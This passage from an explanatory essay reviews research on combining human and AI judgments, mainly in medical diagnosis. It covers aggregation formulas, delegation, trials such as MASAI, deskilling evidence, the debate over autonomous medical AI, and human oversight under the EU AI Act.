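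The formula gives a diagnosis one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplies each list's points by a weight that reflects how accurate the list's source was on a separate set of cases, then adds up the results. Suppose a doctor has a weight of 0.8 and a model has a weight of 1. The doctor puts dengue first, while the model puts lupus first and dengue second. Dengue gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 points and lupus gets 1, so dengue wins. If the model had left out dengue, lupus would have won by 1 to 0.8. With these weights, the doctor can change the order of the model's suggestions, but a diagnosis that the model left out can't come first.

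Adding one physician's list improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The combination also beat the physician alone, so the formula did better than either alone, which people working with an AI usually fail to do. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The physicians could help because they made different mistakes from the models. Depending on the model, its list omitted the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases. In those cases, a single physician had listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, usually in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom named the same wrong disease. The right diagnosis therefore tends to get points from several lists, while the points for wrong answers tend to be spread across different diseases.

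No doctor used these combined lists to treat a patient, and the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice. Their models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also well behind current ones. The best model gained least from a physician's input, and doctors have fewer diagnoses to add when a model misses fewer. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* reports that a preview version of OpenAI's later o1 model did better than practicing physicians using written hospital records.

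A language model can also merge human and machine judgments, though without a fixed formula. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarizes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, who gave five models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the models also received the pooled diagnosis lists of several resident physicians, they put the right diagnosis first more often. A single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes made the model worse. Pooling probably works better because one doctor's mistake carries less weight among several lists.

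The residents in Lam's study also improved after seeing the best model's list, although some of that gain may have come from looking at the case a second time. A model that is given a doctor's view before answering is no longer an independent source. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that such input can make the model's recommendations better or worse.

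### A second person in place of advice

Weights like Zöller's require a record of past accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested what they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a rule that needs no such record.

1. A person and the machine each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without help from the machine, and the majority wins.

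The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired up people who had worked without the AI and calculated what the rule would have decided. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of about 4.5 points.

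Nearly all of this comes from the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. In a typical 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21, and the reverse in 13. The table applies the study's average rates to these 34 disagreements.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (of 21) | Right when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total right (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
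| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody (the AI's answer stands) | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who had already given an answer switched to the AI's correct answer only 34 percent of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, reached the AI's correct answer 71 percent of the time. But the second person was also more likely to make the same mistake as the AI, presumably because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

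On these averages, the tree does only about as well as copying the AI. In individual datasets, it came closer to the AI's accuracy where advised people had fallen short of it, and beat the AI by more where they had beaten it. The tree can't make up for very weak human judges. On Lai and Tan's fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent. If their errors were independent, the tree would be right only about 69 percent of the time.

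The tree also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and some of its advantage over AI advice may come from that extra person. An organization can limit the burden by saving its best people for the disagreements. The least accurate third of participants did 17 points better with the tree than with AI advice when the second person was strong, but about a point worse when the second person was weak.

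Voting works best when people make different mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices diagnosing cancer without an AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. A majority of three such people would be right 75.6 percent of the time if their errors were unrelated, but committees formed from their actual answers were right only 70.5 percent of the time. Advice from an AI made people's errors less alike in this experiment, and voting then helped more, so keeping people away from the AI isn't always the best way to keep their errors different.

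### What a less accurate judge can add

A formula can improve an algorithm by adding a doctor's views, even when the doctor makes the algorithm's results worse by overriding it. This is possible because the formula can use the doctor's view without the doctor's conclusion becoming the final decision.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives the example of two patients with identical chest X-rays. If a doctor correctly says that one has a partly collapsed lung and the other doesn't, the doctor must have information that the X-ray lacks. To look for such information, a researcher can group patients whom the algorithm can't tell apart and check whether the doctor's judgments predict outcomes within each group.

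Suppose an algorithm gives each of 100 emergency patients a 30 percent chance of needing urgent treatment. A doctor is worried about 40 of them, and 20 of those turn out to need it. Of the other 60, 10 need it. The doctor is right in 70 cases, no more than someone who predicted that nobody would need urgent treatment. Yet the doctor's worry separates a group with a 50 percent risk from one with a risk of about 17 percent.

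That matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a patient who needs treatment is three times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the hospital should treat anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. Using the score alone, it would treat all 100 patients, 70 of them unnecessarily. If it also uses the doctor's view, it treats 40, 20 of them unnecessarily, and misses 10. Counting each miss three times, the weighted total of errors falls from 70 to 50.

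For patients with a different score, the doctor's worry might predict nothing, and a good formula would ignore it. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can hardly discover this, because the difference appears only when somebody compares many recorded judgments with outcomes. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies the method to real emergency room triage. The algorithm's risk scores were highly competitive with the physicians' judgments, but those judgments contained information that no algorithm could have extracted from the same data.

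Human judgments don't always contain information the algorithm lacks. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists and an algorithm predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The algorithm was right 67 percent of the time and the therapists 63 percent. Adding the therapists' predictions to the algorithm gave 65 percent, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

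### When the formula double counts

A formula for combining human and AI judgments can wrongly treat them as independent, as the radiologists did with their own and an AI's readings of an X-ray. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyze a popular method that starts with the AI's probabilities and updates them using the person's past record.

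Suppose a doctor has diagnosed a disease in 75 percent of the patients who had it and 25 percent of those who didn't. When this doctor says that a new patient has the disease, the method triples the AI's odds that the patient has it. That is correct if the doctor relied on separate evidence, but if the AI had already taken everything useful from the same image the doctor used, the odds shouldn't change.

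As an AI extracts more information from an image, a person looking at the same image has less to add, and the double counting gets worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with the distorted photographs from Steyvers's experiment. They adjusted an image-recognition network's calibration and found that the best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions.

In another experiment, simulated people classified skin lesions using only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the network used only the image. This time, the best-calibrated network produced the best results when combined with their judgments. The method is therefore better suited to cases like child protection, where the worker has heard a new allegation that isn't reflected in the score, than to cases where a person and an algorithm read the same X-ray.

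One way to avoid the problem is to fit the formula to cases that each have a record of the person's answer, the machine's answer and the truth. The fitted formula can then reflect how much the person's answer adds to each machine score. Separate accuracy records for the person and the machine can't show this, because they don't include how often both are wrong on the same case.

### Dividing the cases

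Delegation gives each case to either the machine or a person instead of merging their judgments. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer."

1. The machine gives an answer and the probability that it is right.
2. A second model uses the same data to estimate the probability that a person would be right about this case.
3. If the person's probability is higher, the case goes to the person, who decides without the machine's answer. Otherwise the machine's answer stands.

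An organization can also give a person only the cases where their advantage is large enough to justify the time. Agarwal's rule for X-rays did this, and it gave radiologists at most about half the cases. Online platforms already use a version of delegation in which a model removes obviously prohibited posts and moderators decide about ambiguous ones. In 2020, Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar went further by training a model that detects cancer in lymph nodes to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest.

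Delegation gives each case to either a person or an AI, so nobody sees both answers and nobody can double count them or cling to a first opinion. But it works less well when the person has information that the rule for assigning cases doesn't use. Suppose an AI is right about 80 percent of patients whose X-rays look a certain way. For half of these patients, the medical history is decisive and a doctor is right 95 percent of the time. For the other half, the history doesn't help and the doctor is right 60 percent of the time. A rule based only on the X-ray can't separate the two groups, so it compares the AI's 80 percent with the doctor's average of 77.5 percent and assigns every patient to the AI. If the doctor took only the patients with a decisive history and the AI took the rest, they would be right about 87.5 percent of patients overall.

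Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combination is the more natural choice when people know a great deal that the machine doesn't. In this example, though, the doctor would have to give more than a yes or no. A formula that received only the doctor's answer would still use the AI's answer in every disagreement, because the AI is right more often on average. If the doctor also noted whether the history had settled the question, the formula could use the doctor's answer in those cases. The hospital would then save no labor, because a doctor would have to examine every patient.

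The MASAI trial tested a partial form of delegation in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either that system or one in which software first scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

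In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The trial tested delegation and assisted decisions together. The workload fell because of the delegation rule, which determined who read which images. The higher detection rate probably came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw, since removing a second reader can't by itself reveal more cancers.

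Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, since many of these cancers were missed at the earlier screening. In follow-up results published in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new system was not meaningfully worse. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would do alone.

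### Two opinions and a comparison

A hospital that wants a doctor to make every decision can still change how the machine's answer reaches the doctor. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and GPT-4 each assessed the case, and GPT-4 then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could question GPT-4 before giving a final answer.

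This design removes some of the ways doctors in Goh's trial could lose GPT-4's advantage. Doctors in this trial didn't have to decide whether to consult GPT-4 or which details to include, because the instructions told them to paste in the whole case. The trial used the same six cases and scoring as Goh's. Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion before forming their own scored 85 percent on average, and those who saw it afterward scored 82 percent. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone.

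The paper's summary gives GPT-4 alone a score of about 90 percent, but its results section gives an average of 87. Neither group of doctors did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone, though the trial had only 30 GPT-4 answers to compare and could have missed a difference of several points. The trial found augmentation but no sign of synergy.

The 75 percent comes from one group of doctors' first answers, before they saw GPT-4's opinion. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so some of this group's improvement to 82 percent may come from having a second chance to answer. The doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first had no second chance, so their 10-point lead over the unassisted answers is better evidence that the system helped.

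It is harder to say how much the written comparison contributed, because every doctor who received GPT-4's opinion could also get the comparison. Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first could skip the comparison, but they scored at least as well as those who went first. In about 10 percent of the cases where the doctor went first, GPT-4 failed to display the comparison. Prior experience with generative AI may also help explain why doctors in this trial gained more than those in Goh's. Only 8 percent had never used it, compared with 32 percent in Goh's trial.

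Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. In the second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after doctors consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which also compares AI help during and after a doctor's own reasoning, likewise reports that doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Its AI helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, which few doctors will have seen.

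A doctor who reads GPT-4's opinion first may not form an independent one, and GPT-4 tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses when it received them first. Software could avoid both problems by having the doctor and the model each give an answer before seeing the other's. The doctor might then defend that first answer, as the advised people in the confirmation tree study did, so a hospital would have to test whether the extra independence is worth that risk.

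### Finding out who was right

People may also combine judgments better if they learn from their mistakes, which few experiments have allowed them to do. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

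In comparisons with feedback, people working with an AI did slightly better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = +0.12), while in those without feedback they did slightly worse (g = -0.17). The range of plausible values for each figure includes zero, and the evidence that the two figures differ is tentative.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy then averaged +0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without it. This would help explain why explanations had so little effect overall in the meta-analysis. An explanation such as "this review uses many superlatives" sounds reasonable whether or not superlatives are a sign of a fake review. People who later find out which reviews were fake can learn when to believe it. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so those that provided it may have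 differed in other ways.

In three experiments with detailed enough data, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was more accurate than they were, but only when the task gave them useful clues about when to do so. If people can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, feedback can still teach them how often to follow it, but not which answers to follow.

Working with an AI may also improve people's own judgment. In *Tool and Trainer?*, some novices had the AI only during training and others only during the final task. Those who trained with it and then worked alone detected 74.7 percent of the cases they were looking for, slightly more than the other group's 70.6 percent. People may learn much less from experience if they don't deliberately compare their predictions with outcomes. The therapists who predicted self-injury showed no sign of becoming more accurate as they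 treated more patients, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

### What an organization has to know first

Feedback, formulas and delegation rules all depend on knowing how often the person and the machine are right about each kind of case, not just overall. A hospital that knows only that its AI is right 85 percent of the time and its doctors 80 percent can't tell which patients the doctors should take. It also has to know how far their errors overlap. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that, apart from trivial exceptions, no fixed rule for merging calibrated forecasts is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst individual forecast. A formula that works for one group of doctors and one model may therefore fail for another.

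This knowledge has to be more detailed when the person is more skilled. An expert may be better than the machine at some rare combinations of symptoms and worse at others that look similar, and an ideal delegation rule would have to tell them all apart. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model able to do this might capture so much of the expert's judgment that the expert would no longer be needed. In practice, an organization has to delegate cases in broad groups and accept that some will go to the wrong decision-maker.

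Experimenters can usually measure accuracy because they already know the right answers. In child protection, the Colorado score predicts what happens over two years, and by then the workers, the families' circumstances and the score may have changed. A worker who gets feedback two years after a decision has probably forgotten the reasons for it.

In bail, the obstacle is selective labels. Fitting a formula to court records would show how informative a judge's worries are only among people the judge released anyway, presumably those the judge worried about least. Estimates like Angelova's are averages based on other judges' cases and don't show which of an individual judge's overrides were mistakes.

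Delegation creates a similar gap. Once a hospital leaves certain X-rays to the machine, it stops collecting radiologists' opinions of them, so it can't tell whether the machine has become worse than the radiologists at reading them. It can keep checking by sending a small random share of those X-rays to a radiologist who doesn't see the machine's answer, and by following up the patients whatever the two readings show. This takes up some of the time delegation was supposed to save.

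## What a human check adds as the machine improves

A doctor who reviews every answer from a machine can correct its mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. As the machine improves, the doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a right answer.

### Fewer mistakes to correct

Suppose a doctor answers 75 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. The table applies the formula for disagreements to 10,000 cases. The fourth column shows how often the doctor must choose the right answer when the two disagree for the final decisions to be as accurate as the AI's alone.

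| AI's accuracy | Disagreements where the AI is right | Disagreements where the doctor is right | Correct choices needed to match the AI | Accuracy if the doctor chooses correctly 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 57% | 86% |
| 90% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% | 90% |
| 95% | 2,375 | 375 | 86% | 92% |
| 99% | 2,475 | 75 | 97% | 93% |

A doctor who chooses correctly in three quarters of disagreements with an AI raises accuracy by 6 points when the AI is right 80 percent of the time. With the same skill, the doctor adds nothing when the AI is right 90 percent of the time and lowers accuracy by about 6 points when it is right 99 percent of the time. Accuracy with the doctor's review still rises from 86 to 93 percent over that range, but the AI's own accuracy rises more, from 80 to 99 percent.

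Reaching 97 percent takes restraint more than exceptional judgment, since a doctor who always followed the AI would manage it. With an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the doctor disagrees in 2,550 cases and is right in only 75 of them. Doctors would probably override the AI less as they saw how seldom it was wrong, as the radiologists with the blood-clot tool did. They would then do less damage, but they would also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

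A doctor's review can be worthwhile even when the AI is 99 percent accurate, if the doctor has information the AI lacks. Suppose that in 100 of the 10,000 cases, the patient tells the doctor something that settles the question, and that the AI, without this information, is wrong in 50 of those 100. The doctor would remove half of the AI's 100 errors by overriding it only in those 50 cases. In the other 9,900 cases, however, the doctor is right in less than 2 percent of disagreements, so about 50 overrides on a hunch would cancel the gain.

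Correlated errors make the doctor's task harder. With a 95 percent accurate AI and a correlation of 0.2, the doctor would have to choose correctly in 92 percent of disagreements instead of 86. The number of AI errors the doctor could correct would fall from 375 to about 186, and to almost none at a correlation of 0.4.

### The argument for AI without a doctor

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They think AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, suggesting possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

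They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they say, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor assigned to catch its errors will tend to make care worse. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel, a bioethicist, gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. If that AI were paired with the doctor from the table, who is right 75 percent of the time, it would be right in 997 of every 1,000 disagreements. Nobody has shown that a medical AI is that accurate in ordinary practice.

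Most of the evidence that AI beats doctors in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) comes from simulated or written cases. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians gave favorable ratings to how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with real patients, people who used a voice program to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial did not compare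 the program with a doctor who used it.

Emanuel and his coauthors support their claim that a doctor makes a better AI worse with the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the 2025 review of 52 clinical studies and the American trial in which GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors using it. These studies show what usually happens when one person sees an answer and decides freely whether to accept it, but not that it has to happen. Doctors nearly matched GPT-4 on treatment decisions, and merging diagnosis lists by formula did better than the models alone.

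Two of the four authors have a financial stake in AI, which is a reason to look at how they chose their evidence. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the four set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their own evidence includes GPT-4, which is also obsolete. Newer models probably strengthen their claim about AI alone, but are less informative about how doctors will use a model that is rarely wrong. The four authors also make an exception for radiology, where they think AI hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

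The oncologist Vinay Prasad defends the claim as plausible and points out that *JAMA* often publishes essays by people who profit from what they recommend. He is right that a conflict of interest doesn't refute an argument, but it does make independent tests more valuable.

### Which replies answer the argument

According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies didn't examine real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that few did, and says a lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules has held back real-world tests.

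Written cases, like those in the American diagnosis trial, tend to favor AI. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI often outperforms doctors when it gets "a curated set of facts," and that doctors may then get in its way. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts are important. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that these laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms, and that one turned "the worst headache of their life" into "a bad headache." The criticism is fair, but a real patient could still leave out a symptom that seemed irrelevant.

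A reader commenting on Prasad's post adds that a patient's file may be wrong. A misdiagnosis may have passed from note to note for ten years, and the doctor may be the only one who questions it.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best answer is a study of 461 real visits to a virtual clinic. An AI questioned the patients by chat and recommended treatment. The physicians then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but expert reviewers rated the physicians' recommendations lower than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the study covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, that the AI wasn't confident enough to give a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, and that reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The physicians also may not have read the AI's advice. The study shows that AI can collect useful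 facts from real patients, but not that it can replace a doctor for patients in general.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji questions whether doing better on these tasks means better care. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and have learned that better scores don't always make patients healthier. He points to the Kenyan trial in which AI improved the notes and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. His point counters the essay's claim about the "best medical care," which rests mostly on process measures. But it doesn't show that doctors should stay involved, because the trial tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone. The same doubt also applies to any claim that doctors with AI give the best care.

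The American Medical Association's replies mostly concern other things that doctors do. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists human connection, clinical judgment and accountability among doctors' lasting responsibilities. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which treatment would be more accurate. Whyte's criticism of the use of simulations is more relevant.

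In September 2026, six physician groups, including the AMA, issued a joint statement against portraying AI as inherently better informed than physicians. The American health secretary had praised AI second opinions in those terms a day earlier, according to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better*. The statement stresses that physicians ask questions and understand each patient's circumstances. Where this gives them facts the AI lacks, studies could test whether those facts make decisions more accurate.

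### The chess precedent

An article in Medical Economics suggests that medicine could follow the course of chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The article dates the last win by an unaided person over an unaided computer to 2005, which seems to refer to Ruslan Ponomariov's win over the program Fritz. That game is usually regarded as the last human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

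For some years, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs using three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The article says that programs alone had overtaken the best such teams by 2017, but teams and programs met in only a handful of these tournaments, so it is hard to say exactly when the programs pulled ahead or by how much. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw, which makes it difficult to see whether the person contributes anything.

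Chess resembles the case in the last row of the table. The player and the program see the same board, so the player has no private information, and the rules never change. A doctor whose patient mentions a new symptom, by contrast, may have information the machine lacks. The chess precedent is therefore most relevant to tasks where the machine has all the information the person has, such as reading a scan without a clinical history.

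### Do doctors lose the skill they need for checking?

Emanuel and his coauthors also expect doctors to lose skill as they rely on AI. If the accuracy of the doctor in the table fell from 75 to 65 percent, the doctor would have to choose correctly in 91 percent of disagreements, instead of 86 percent, to match an AI that is 95 percent accurate.

The main evidence comes from Polish doctors performing colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four centers introduced software that highlights suspicious spots, but they still did some procedures without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the centers introduced the software with 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share of these procedures in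 which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't a randomized comparison of the two periods, and the patients differed somewhat. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. But Zhou notes the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and it isn't clear how the centers chose the later patients who were examined without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't change. One possible mechanism is that doctors search less of the screen when software highlights things for them, since an earlier study found their eyes traveled a shorter distance when they used it.

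*Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill in medicine only in this study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in Norway that found no such evidence. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

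| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before the software was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out some loss. The software gave these doctors no measurable help, and they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the measure would miss a decline in finding smaller polyps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that doctors who had trained with such software later performed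 better. Routine use may weaken skills in some settings, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally does.

A lost skill matters only if somebody will need it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who operated through small incisions wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many complications without open surgery. But a hospital that expects doctors to take over when its computers fail has to have them practice working without the computers.

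### What else a person may be there to do

All the accuracy comparisons so far concern one purpose of human review, correcting mistakes in individual cases. A hospital may want people involved for other reasons even if their corrections do more harm than good.

Somebody has to notice when a system has failed or conditions have changed. A new scanner may produce images unlike those in the AI's training data, or a software error may feed a system zeros, as happened in Allegheny County. People can notice such failures even when they are poor at correcting individual cases. If the 75 percent doctor independently reads 1,000 cases, the doctor and a 99 percent accurate AI will disagree on about 255. If the AI's accuracy falls to 90 percent, they will disagree on about 300. A hospital that knows its usual number would recognize that the increase was more than chance, although the doctor is still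 wrong in most of the disagreements. A fall from 99 to 97 percent would add only about 10 disagreements and would probably go unnoticed unless the hospital followed up on the patients.

People also have to choose which errors matter most. Accuracy figures don't show how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier cancer diagnosis. A hospital can make part of this choice in advance by setting a cut-off, without having a doctor review each answer, but individual patients may want something else. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine because patients differ in their goals and circumstances. If a patient with a short life expectancy declines a recommended test and the doctor agrees, an accuracy study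 might count the doctor's decision as an error.

Finally, people want someone to answer for the decision. Parsons and Rodman think this is the clinician's lasting role, but only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. A doctor who approves hundreds of answers a day with no time to think about them takes the blame but has little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

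Making doctors answer for results can also affect their accuracy. Littrell quotes Richard Anderson, who heads a malpractice insurer, as saying that a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation has violated the standard of care if the patient does badly. That gives doctors a reason to reject unusual advice even when they think it is right. A hospital or manufacturer could take responsibility instead. Doctors can also answer for relying on a well-tested instrument without redoing its work, as they already do with laboratory blood counts. But Emanuel himself says nobody has settled who would be liable for an autonomous AI's mistakes.

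### What oversight rules ask of people

Laws often require human oversight without separating these purposes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

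The Act became law in 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they depend on abilities that people mostly lack, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He thinks the policies therefore do harm, because a nominal human check lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the person who missed the error. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, before using it. The public would then have a say in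 whether to approve it.

The evidence supports Green on correcting single cases. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but awareness gives little protection. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors that misled doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of training. The patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS and cited a muscle test that wasn't in the case. Bihorac also cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians whose accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used helped little.

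Green's criticism is weaker against the parts of Article 14 about spotting malfunctions and stopping a system. Allegheny's workers partly compensated for wrong scores, though they didn't know about the software error. But one worker sees too few cases to detect most changes in accuracy, so an organization has to collect and compare the results.

### Checking samples, with help from other machines

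An organization can have its experts audit a sample of cases rather than review every one. In the time it takes to spend two minutes on each of 10,000 cases, doctors could spend 40 minutes on each of 500, which is enough to look up the patient's later results or ask a second doctor. If an audit finds that the AI often misreads a certain kind of scan, the developer can fix the problem for all later patients, whereas an override helps one patient.

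Utah uses a version of this in a pilot program that lets an AI renew some prescriptions. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handled that class on its own. An initial check can't show whether performance declines later, so the sampling has to continue. Random samples also reveal little about rare errors, because 500 cases from a 99 percent accurate system will contain only about five mistakes. An auditor can find more by adding cases where the AI was unsure or another model disagreed.

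Other models can also help people check an answer. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. A person shown a possible bug in a specific line only has to decide whether it is real, which is often easier than finding it.

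The kind of help an AI gives affects how well people use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI assistant with people who were checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. The researchers also used the AI's confidence to choose between the human's rating and the AI's, which gave better results than either achieved alone.

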